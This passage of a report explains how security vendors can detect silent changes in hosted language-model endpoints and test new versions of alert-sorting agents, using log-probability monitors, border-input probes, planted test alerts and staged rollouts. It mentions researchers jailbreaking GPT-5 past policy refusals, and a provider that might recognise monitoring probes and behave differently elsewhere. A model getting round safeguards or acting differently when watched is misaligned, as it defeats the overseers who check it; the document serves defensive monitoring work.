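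Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37. That figure partly reflects which endpoints the researchers could monitor, since most of them served open models. Rates give a fairer comparison:

| Providers | Endpoints | Years of tracking | Suspected changes | Per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, xAI and Azure | 37 | 11.3 | 3 | 0.27 |
| The other seven | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.08 |

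The other seven providers still had about four times as many suspected changes per year of tracking. Of the three suspected changes at the larger companies, one was on xAI's Grok 4 and two were on Azure, at least one of them on GPT-4o.

OpenAI's own endpoints had no suspected changes in 6.9 years of tracking. This is reassuring for vendors that pin an OpenAI snapshot, but the evidence is limited because a true rate of 0.4 changes per year would still produce no alarms about 6% of the time. One of these endpoints was the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, whose behaviour appeared to shift between May and June 2026, but the monitoring ended too early to show whether that shift was real.

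The evidence that these 37 were real updates is also incomplete. In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of an endpoint, so the number of separate events may be 35. Another change, at the host Chutes, was probably harmless, because the tokens looked different but their probabilities stayed the same. This suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text.

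A different monitor, built by Leshin and colleagues, sends 800 very short requests per check and compares the spread of the answers with an earlier baseline. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the host Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, though it had apparently kept the same model.

Many endpoints don't allow log-probability tracking. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Providers can also block the method without meaning to. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, so one-token requests stopped working there but still worked on OpenAI's own API.

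### B3IT: watching two nearly tied tokens

In February 2026, a team that included several of the same researchers published a method that needs only the text of the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls it Black-Box Border Input Tracking, or B3IT. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

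Such prompts are extremely sensitive at low temperatures. A model gives each possible token a score, and if two tokens are far ahead of all others and their scores differ by d, the chance of the higher one at temperature T is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose that "red" and "blue" are tied after a certain prompt, and an update raises the score of "red" by 0.02:

| Temperature | Chance of "red" before | Chance of "red" after |
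|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 88% |
| 0.001 | 50% | almost 100% |

At a temperature of 1, a monitor would need about 78,000 answers to have a good chance of noticing the shift. At 0.001, a handful is enough, because the model's answers change from an even mix of "red" and "blue" to "red" every time. An ordinary prompt, where one answer is already well ahead, would not reveal the shift at that temperature, because the model would give that answer both before and after the update.

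Exact ties are common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. They arise because computers round the scores and because the serving noise described earlier keeps changing which score is higher. B3IT therefore relies partly on the same variation that makes a simple comparison of answers unreliable.

The researchers find border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They then send each border input 50 times to measure its normal mix of answers. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each. If the endpoint hasn't changed, a prompt evenly split between two answers will still give three identical answers 25% of the time, so this result from one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of all five prompts doing so is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%.

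B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 in detecting altered copies of nine small open models, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 per year. The best text-only alternative, a version of model equality testing, reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 per year. B3IT also reached 0.87 for models trained on just one extra example.

The researchers found border inputs on 102 of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. Only one is firmly confirmed, and the host had documented it. Together AI recorded in its public changelog that on 29 January it redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Two other changes, both involving the same DeepSeek model at other hosts, may have been similar replacements.

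Many newer models reason before they answer, and if the API hides the reasoning, B3IT can't see the first token. Two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock failed for this reason. Whether B3IT works can also depend on the host. The researchers found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API but none on Bedrock after nearly 15,000 requests. A vendor also has to find new border inputs after most changes, because an update usually breaks the ties.

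### What these monitors miss in a security agent

This kind of monitor can raise an alarm when the agent's decisions haven't changed, as may have happened with Parasail's new hardware. It can also miss changes that do affect those decisions. A monitor that sent "x" to the API would not have detected the length limit in Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026, and it would not detect a security vendor's edits to its own prompt.

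The alarms are still useful for deciding when to investigate an endpoint, for instance by running the vendor's reference alert set. At the average alarm rate in the field study, a vendor would investigate each endpoint less than once a year. Skipping scheduled tests because no alarm had sounded would be a mistake.

A more serious gap is that this monitoring could miss changes to safety classifiers. The letter "x" contains nothing suspicious, so the log-probabilities could stay exactly the same when a developer tightens its cybersecurity filter. Methods that identify which model is answering have a similar problem. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites LLMmap, which can tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy using eight questions. But during OpenAI's diversions in February 2026, eight harmless questions could have gone to the right model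 while a security agent's requests went to the older one.

A vendor can reduce this gap by adding probes that contain attack commands or phishing text. For each probe, it would record whether the model answered, refused or stopped halfway, and which model name was returned. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026), an exploratory study, provides some support for testing by subject. It found that tests aimed at particular areas of risk revealed declines that overall scores had missed, though it did not cover alert sorting.

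The developer may count probes like these as suspicious traffic, so a vendor that sent hundreds an hour could trigger the suspension it was trying to detect. It would be safer to send a few a day and, on OpenAI's API, to give them their own `safety_identifier`, so that a suspension might affect only the test user.

Developers' terms of service are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broader bans on using the service to build competing products. These terms are probably not aimed at a vendor that privately checks an endpoint it pays for, but the wording is unclear, and publishing the results would be riskier. Monitoring also assumes that the provider treats probes like any other request. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could recognise the probes and keep answering them consistently while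 changing everything else, though being caught would damage its reputation.

### Planted test alerts

Customers of a hosted security agent usually have no endpoint to probe and see only which alerts the agent closes, escalates or acts on. But they control the machines and accounts that produce the alerts, so they can stage harmless events whose correct verdict they know and check how the agent handles them. None of the monitoring studies tried this, so the case for it is based on reasoning alone.

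A customer might plant three kinds of event on a spare server:

| Planted event | Correct response | Change it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The server sends encrypted random data to the approved backup address at two in the morning | Close | The agent has become more suspicious and may isolate healthy machines |
| The server sends the same data to an unapproved address, using a program named "nightly-backup" | Escalate or isolate | The agent has become readier to accept a cover story |
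| A harmless file on the server contains the text of known attack commands | Any verdict, at the usual speed | A stricter filter is blocking or diverting requests |

Unlike a probe of the model, a planted alert passes through the whole product, including the vendor's system prompt, the toolkit, the filters and the code that turns a verdict into an action. It could therefore reveal that a parser was discarding correct verdicts, which no test of the model alone would show. If the agent asks a person for approval, the customer could sometimes wait more than an hour before replying, which might expose a fault like the one that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning.

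A few planted alerts are enough to detect a severe failure. Suppose the agent normally misses 5% of attacks, and an update raises this to 50%. The customer plants four simulated attacks a day and investigates whenever the agent misses two or more. Before the update, the chance of a false alarm is 1.4% a day, or about one every ten weeks. After the update, the customer has a 69% chance of detecting the failure on the first day. The customer in the earlier example faces a real attack only once every ten days.

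A smaller decline would probably escape notice. If the update raised the miss rate from 5% to 10%, the rule would trigger on only 5% of days, and measuring that rise would take far more test alerts than a customer could plausibly plant. A customer could get more out of a few alerts by applying the idea behind border inputs and planting alerts that the agent closes about half the time and escalates about half the time. The agent's verdicts on these alerts should change with a small shift in its caution, while an obvious attack may get the same verdict throughout.

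An agent that remembers earlier cases may reuse its old verdict on a repeated planted alert instead of judging the evidence again. Changing the file names, times and amounts of data makes this less likely, but the new details could themselves change the verdict. The customer also has to use a machine and an account that it can do without for a while, since the agent may isolate the machine or disable the account.

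When the agent's verdict on a planted alert changes, the customer has to rule out causes on its own side, such as a new permission, a missing log or a rule that an analyst taught the agent last week. Comparing results with other customers would help. If 15 of 20 organisations that plant the same alert see the verdict change on the same day, their own settings are an unlikely explanation, and something has probably changed at the vendor or upstream of it. They would still need the vendor's records to find out whether it was the model, the prompt or a filter.

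## Testing and staging a new version of an alert-sorting agent

When a security vendor plans a change itself, such as moving to a newer model snapshot or editing its system prompt, it can test the change before any customer depends on it. This testing can matter a lot, because different models gave very different verdicts on the same alerts in two benchmarks from 2026.

### How far models differ on the same alerts

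*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench. Its alert-sorting part has 135 network alerts, each with a recording of the traffic that triggered it. Four models had to decide whether each alert was a real attack or a false alarm.

ALERT-BENCH, by Tsegai and colleagues, is harder because the agent receives only the alert and has to search the organisation's logs for evidence. The main test used one snapshot of GPT-4.1 and 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a real attack sequence. Five common ways of organising the agent's work missed 40.4% to 70.2% of the attack alerts, while the researchers' own design, which has a separate challenger and judge, missed 3.1%. The researchers then ran their design on 300 of the alerts with five open-weight models.

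| Benchmark | Model | Attacks missed | False alarms treated as attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIABench | GPT-5 | 3 of 55 | 0 of 80 |
| SIABench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 55 | 7 of 80 |
| SIABench | DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 of 55 | 12 of 80 |
| SIABench | GPT-4o mini | 8 of 55 | 34 of 80 |
| ALERT-BENCH | Qwen3.5 9B | 4 of 54 | 1 of 246 |
| ALERT-BENCH | Gemma 4 31B | 0 of 54 | 31 of 246 |
| ALERT-BENCH | GPT-OSS 120B | 21 of 54 | 5 of 246 |
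| ALERT-BENCH | Llama 3.1 70B | 13 of 54 | 30 of 246 |
| ALERT-BENCH | Llama 3.1 8B | 49 of 54 | 43 of 246 |

(The ALERT-BENCH counts follow from the precision and recall that the researchers report.)

Overall accuracy on SIABench's alerts ranged from 69% to 98%. If a vendor replaced Qwen with Gemma in the ALERT-BENCH agent, the agent would catch every attack in the sample but flag 31 harmless alerts as attacks, up from one with Qwen.

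Neither benchmark tested successive versions of one model on alert sorting. The closest comparison is in another part of SIABench, where models answered 229 questions about 25 security incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% correctly, averaged over the incidents, compared with 71% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on the hardest memory-analysis incident, the newer model answered 5 of 15 questions correctly and the older one 8. That difference could be chance, because scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o varied across three runs of each task even at temperature zero, since one wrong command could derail an investigation.

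SIABench's scores for GPT-5 also leave out refusals, which a vendor would face. The model produced policy-violation errors, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, to let it complete every task. A vendor could hardly build a jailbreak into a product, so it should count each refusal as a failure in its own tests.

Better evidence about successive versions comes from outside security. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. The average score rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on all three sets of questions. But GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 5.0% to 8.3% of the questions in each set, meaning that the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation.

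The results also depended on the starting version. Sol did reliably worse than GPT-5.5 on 15% of the olympiad mathematics problems, but reliably worse than GPT-5.4 on only 5%. A vendor therefore has to compare a new version with the one its agent uses now, and a published comparison with another version may mislead it.

### Same accuracy, different mistakes

A vendor can compare two versions by running both on a reference alert set, a fixed collection of alerts with known correct answers. Suppose the set has 1,000 alerts and each version gets 30 wrong:

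| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 950 | 20 |
| **Old version wrong** | 20 | 10 |

Both versions are 97% accurate on the 1,000 cases, but 20 of the new version's 30 mistakes are on cases that the old version judged correctly. Researchers call these mistakes negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training*, an early paper on the problem, defines the negative flip rate as negative flips divided by all cases, here 20 / 1,000, or 2%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also measures negative flips as a share of the new version's errors, here 20 / 30, or 67%.

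McNemar's test, the usual statistical test for paired results, would show no difference between the two versions because it tests only for a change in accuracy, and their accuracy is the same. It excludes the 960 alerts on which both versions were right or both were wrong, leaving 40. If the update left accuracy unchanged, each of these would be equally likely to be newly wrong or newly right, so about 20 should be newly wrong. Exactly 20 are, which gives a p-value of 1. The p-value would also be 1 with 200 newly wrong and 200 newly right decisions.

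On the 300 alerts in ALERT-BENCH, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B missed the same number of attacks and raised the same number of false alarms. They disagreed on two alerts, and each model was right about one. A vendor that switched from one model to the other would see the same totals, even though one previously correct decision would now be wrong.

Newly wrong decisions matter because of their consequences, which the overall total ignores. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 reference alerts are attacks:

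| Type of mistake | Old version | Newly wrong | Newly right | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack closed | 5 | 14 | 2 | 17 |
| Healthy machine isolated | 25 | 6 | 18 | 13 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The new version makes about half as many false isolations but misses more than three times as many attacks. If the invented vendor's 1,000 customers face 100 real attacks a day, missed attacks rise from 5 to 17 a day. McNemar's test detects this increase if the vendor applies it to the attacks alone. The new version alone missed 14 attacks and the old version alone missed 2, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. The vendor should therefore test each type of mistake separately.

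Someone also has to read the 20 cases that only the new version got wrong, which takes a little over three hours at ten minutes each. Tests don't measure how much worse it is to isolate a hospital's main file server than a spare laptop. Wrongly isolating the server even once might be enough to reject a version with better averages.

Testing may matter even more for minor updates. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of updates to open models, found that updates with smaller overall gains had more negative flips. Vendors also cannot easily predict which cases will turn wrong. Sheng and Lu compared warning signs such as the new model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' output probabilities. The best sign varied with the task, and combining several rarely helped. Many of these measurements also work only on open models.

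### What the reference alerts should contain

A reference set can be large and still include too few serious attacks. In ALERT-BENCH, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, in which an intruder looks for weak points in a website. The researchers' agent missed only 3 of those 220, but it missed four of the other five, which came from a scan for running services and from attempts to gain administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but the overall miss rate of 3.1% is plainly weak evidence of how the agent handles an intruder who is already inside. A vendor needs to add rare, damaging attacks deliberately, even though this makes the set less like an ordinary day's alerts.

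It can also include altered copies of the same alert. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update can reduce a model's robustness as well as its accuracy. The new model may still classify an input correctly but misclassify a manipulated copy that the old model classified correctly. For instance, the vendor could add copies of the two o'clock transfer with the "nightly-backup" cover story.

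Some labels will be unreliable. Three of the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH were identical to harmless log lines except for the time and a process number. A version that gets such an alert wrong may have lacked the information to get it right.

Tsegai and colleagues adjusted their agent's instructions on 170 alerts that they kept out of the reported tests. A vendor also needs to keep the alerts it uses to edit the prompt separate from the reference alerts it uses for testing. If it edits the prompt until the agent sorts the reference alerts correctly, the score will overstate how much the agent has improved.

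*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes adding earlier failures to the fixed test set and rerunning it whenever the model, prompt, document collection or retrieval method changes. For a security agent, that would include changes to the stored notes and lessons it reads. The tests check whether outputs meet requirements rather than whether their wording matches, since two good case notes can differ in every sentence.

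### Separating an update from chance

If an updated agent gets 20 of 1,000 test alerts wrong that the old version got right, the vendor can't blame the update without knowing how many newly wrong decisions would appear if it ran the old version twice. The vendor can't work this out from the number of mistakes in one run. If the old version always gets 10 alerts wrong and has a 50% chance of getting each of another 40 wrong, it makes 30 mistakes on average, and a second run produces about 40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 newly wrong decisions. If it always gets 10 wrong and has a 10% chance of getting each of another 200 wrong, it still averages 30 mistakes, but a second run produces about 200 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 newly wrong decisions. In the second case, the 20 newly wrong decisions may have nothing to do with the update.

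When Chishti and Oyinloye tested several Claude models by hand, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign of a silent change in the infrastructure, but one run per day isn't enough to distinguish such a change from ordinary variation.

Single runs also miss real changes. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which single runs missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged ones. The remedy is to run each alert several times on both versions. If the old version is right in all ten runs and the new one in only two of ten, chance is a very unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.0007 in Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). If the new version is right in seven of ten, chance remains plausible (p ≈ 0.21).

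Testing each of 1,000 alerts at a 5% significance threshold could produce up to about 50 false findings. Xu and Wu used a stricter procedure that limits the expected share of findings that are false to 5%. To check the procedure, they randomly shuffled the two versions' answers 1,000 times and repeated the whole analysis each time. In at least 95% of the shuffles, the analysis found no reliable change on any question.

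Repeating the test is affordable. Running 1,000 alerts ten times on each of two versions takes 20,000 investigations, which would cost about $2,200 at the average of $0.109 per alert that Tsegai and colleagues report for their agent. Rerunning only the 20 suspicious alerts would cost less, but it would miss alerts that the new version got right the first time only by chance.

### How many alerts a test needs

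The reference set contains only situations that the vendor thought of, so testing against it can miss problems. Weeks of internal tests in 2026 failed to catch the problem with Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code. A vendor therefore also has to watch the new version on live alerts, and the number of alerts determines how quickly the vendor can learn anything.

Suppose an update doubles the share of alerts that lead to a false isolation from 0.5% to 1%. The number of alerts needed for each version is approximately

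n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value z₁ = 1.96 sets the risk of a false finding at 5%, counting rises and falls, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. This gives

n = 2.80² × (0.004975 + 0.0099) / 0.005² ≈ 4,700

A single customer with 200 alerts a day needs about 23 days on the new version, plus records covering an equal period on the old one. During its time on the new version, the customer would have about 47 false isolations instead of 23.

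The vendor can do this much faster. Suppose it gives the new version to 50 of its 1,000 customers, who together produce 10,000 alerts a day. It should see about 50 false isolations that day if the rate is unchanged and about 100 if the rate has doubled. If the vendor stops the rollout at 70, a version with an unchanged rate would trigger a stop on only about 0.4% of days, and a version with a doubled rate would trigger one on more than 99.9%. No single customer could be that certain after one day of its own alerts.

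The calculation assumes that somebody labels each isolation as right or wrong on the same day, which is usually realistic for false isolations. It also assumes that errors are independent. If a new program release causes false isolations in batches of five, fifty isolations come from only ten separate events, and an unchanged version of the agent would reach 70 on about 14% of days. Comparing the first group with the other 950 customers on the same day helps, because the release affects both groups.

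That comparison works best if the vendor picks the first group at random within each industry and company size. Volunteers are easier to recruit and have agreed to the risk, but they probably have more security staff than the average customer. They may report false isolations faster, but their results may poorly predict what would happen at a small firm.

Missed attacks are much harder to count. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10% takes about 430 attacks per version by the same formula. A customer that meets one attack every ten days would need almost 12 years. The first group of 50 customers meets five attacks a day and would need 86 days, or longer in practice, because nobody can identify every missed attack immediately. With a reference set of 430 labelled attacks, the vendor could detect the rise in one test, at least for the kinds of attack in the set. A small first group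 therefore protects mainly against false isolations, and the vendor has to look for missed attacks by other means.

### Shadow runs

One way to test a new version is a shadow run, in which it judges live alerts but cannot act on them. Microsoft's *Design to support foundation model life cycles* describes the mechanism as traffic mirroring, where a component in front of the agent sends a copy of each request to the new version while the old one continues to serve users. In a security agent, the old version's verdict would trigger the action, while the vendor's code would store the new version's verdict and block its attempts to isolate a machine or close an alert.

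Analysts need to examine only the alerts on which the two versions disagree. If that is 4% of alerts, as in the reference example, the first group's 10,000 daily alerts produce 400 disagreements, which would take about 67 hours to review. The vendor can begin with alerts that the old version escalated and the new one would have closed, since these could be newly missed attacks. Comparing the versions does not reveal attacks that both miss.

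Several details can spoil a shadow run's comparison of the old and new versions. Both versions should see the logs only up to the same moment. Otherwise, if the old version isolates a machine while the new one is still searching the logs, the new one may find the isolation and treat it as evidence of an attack. The new version must not write to the memory that the old one reads. Analysts can't be expected to answer questions from both versions, so a shadow run is a poor test of long conversations.

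A shadow run also roughly doubles the model cost for the customers involved. At $0.109 per alert, it would cost about $1,100 a day for the first group and $22,000 a day for all 1,000 customers. It sends more attack text to the model's developer, which could bring the vendor closer to a suspension under rules like OpenAI's.

### The first group, widening and return

After the shadow run, the vendor can begin a staged rollout, giving the new version control over a small group and widening it only if no harm shows. A cautious sequence for the invented vendor might be:

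1. Both versions judge the reference alerts several times, and analysts read the newly wrong decisions.
2. The new version runs in shadow for the 50 customers in the first group.
3. The new version takes over for those customers for at least one full day, at first perhaps only recommending isolations.
4. The vendor widens the rollout to 250 customers, then to all 1,000, checking the results at each step.
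5. The old version stays ready throughout, and the vendor moves customers back if a stopping rule is met.

If an update raised false isolations to 5% of alerts, as in the original fleet example, the first group would reach the limit of 70 in about three and a half hours. If all customers had received the update at the same time, they would have had about 1,400 false isolations by then.

Under Microsoft's guidance, a tested prompt and model also have to be deployed together, because vendors write prompts for particular models. Traffic splitting must never combine the old prompt with the new model. For a security agent, the same rule should cover a whole investigation, so that the same version begins and finishes a case.

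*Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) recommends manual upgrades for high-risk applications. It also distinguishes the model version from the API version, which defines the format of requests and answers, and calls changing both together the riskiest kind of migration. If the agent starts failing after both have changed, the vendor can't easily tell which change caused the failures.

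A security vendor would need to adapt his sample code for testing a new version before relying on it. The code scores answers already stored in the test data for relevance, factual support and harmful content, but it doesn't collect new answers from the model under test. The vendor would have to add that step and compare each verdict with the correct one.

To move back to the old version, the vendor has to switch the model, restore the matching prompt and any notes the new version wrote to the agent's memory, then recheck the alerts that the new version closed. It may need to move back only part of the service. The AI Wire's *Microsoft Foundry details six-phase process for migrating LLM models* (2026) summarises an example in which a fictional retailer found delays with its first live users that earlier tests had missed. The retailer returned the time-critical part of its service to the old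 model and left the rest on the new one. A security vendor could likewise keep the new version for phishing email and use the old one for decisions about isolation. In a proof of concept, Sheng and Lu tried sending back to the old model only the cases where the new model was most likely to make errors that the old one would not. Both approaches work only while the old model remains available.

### Who can hold a change back

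The vendor can carry out the whole sequence only for changes it controls:

| Change | Who can stage it | What the vendor can return to |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to the vendor's system prompt | Security vendor | The saved prompt |
| Move to a new snapshot | Security vendor, if it pinned the old one | The old snapshot, until it retires |
| New choice of models in Microsoft's model router | Microsoft, or the vendor if it chose its own list | Models still in service |
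| New safety classifier or serving software | Model developer or cloud host | Usually nothing |

InfoQ (2026) reported in August that Microsoft's model router, a service that selects a model for each request, had added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and dropped four older models that had reached the end of their service. The new selection applied automatically to teams using the default settings, but not to teams that had chosen their own list of models. A vendor on the default settings would therefore have had no first group of customers to test the change on, because all its customers would have received it at once.

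A customer that builds its own agent can use the same sequence on a smaller scale, for instance by starting with one office, but it may run out of time. According to The AI Wire, a replacement model typically reaches Azure's regional standard service only about two weeks before the old one retires. In two weeks, a customer with 200 alerts a day receives 2,800, which is enough to detect a rise in false isolations from 0.5% to about 1.2% but not a rise to 1%. Nagvekar also warns that the old and new versions may not both be available in the same region, which would rule out a side-by-side test for customers whose logs must stay in that region.

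A customer that buys a hosted agent can run two versions only if the vendor lets it. The customer can still plant test alerts, ask to receive updates in a later group, and limit what the agent may do without approval. Some customers have to be in the first group, so a vendor might rotate which customers go first or offer them a lower price.

### The cost of waiting

Testing delays the benefit when the new version is better. Suppose it would miss 3 of the fleet's 100 daily attacks instead of 5. A 30-day test would then lead to 60 more missed attacks than immediate release. But if the new version is faulty and misses 50 a day, and the vendor takes ten days to notice, releasing it untested would lead to 450 more missed attacks than keeping the old version.

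If q is the probability that the version is faulty, and the test would certainly reveal the fault, the two choices are equally costly when

(1 − q) × 60 = q × 450

which gives q ≈ 12%. The 30-day test is worthwhile only if more than about one update in eight is that bad. A three-day test costs six missed attacks instead of 60 and pays for itself if the probability is above 1.3%. Real tests miss some faults, which raises both thresholds. Even so, several short stages will usually make more sense than one long delay, and an urgent repair might need only a few hours in the first group.

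When a provider retires a model, a vendor can no longer put off switching and may be unable to run the old model for comparison. Jajodia and colleagues could not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet on newly published incidents because Anthropic had withdrawn it. A vendor should therefore run its current version on the reference alerts many times before the model is retired, and keep the complete answers. It can then compare a later model's answers with those records, taking into account how much the old version's answers varied by chance. The records cannot show how the old version would have judged an attack that appeared after its retirement.

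A developer's change to a safety classifier could make the results of a staged rollout misleading. If the developer tightens the classifier while the vendor is testing a new prompt on 50 customers, the change also affects the other 950, and the two groups may look equally good when both have got worse. The vendor therefore also has to compare each group with its own results from the previous week. An alarm from endpoint monitoring can prompt the vendor to rerun the reference alerts, but by then the change has already reached every customer. If the results are bad, the vendor can adjust its prompt, switch to a fallback model it has already tested or stop the agent from acting without approval.
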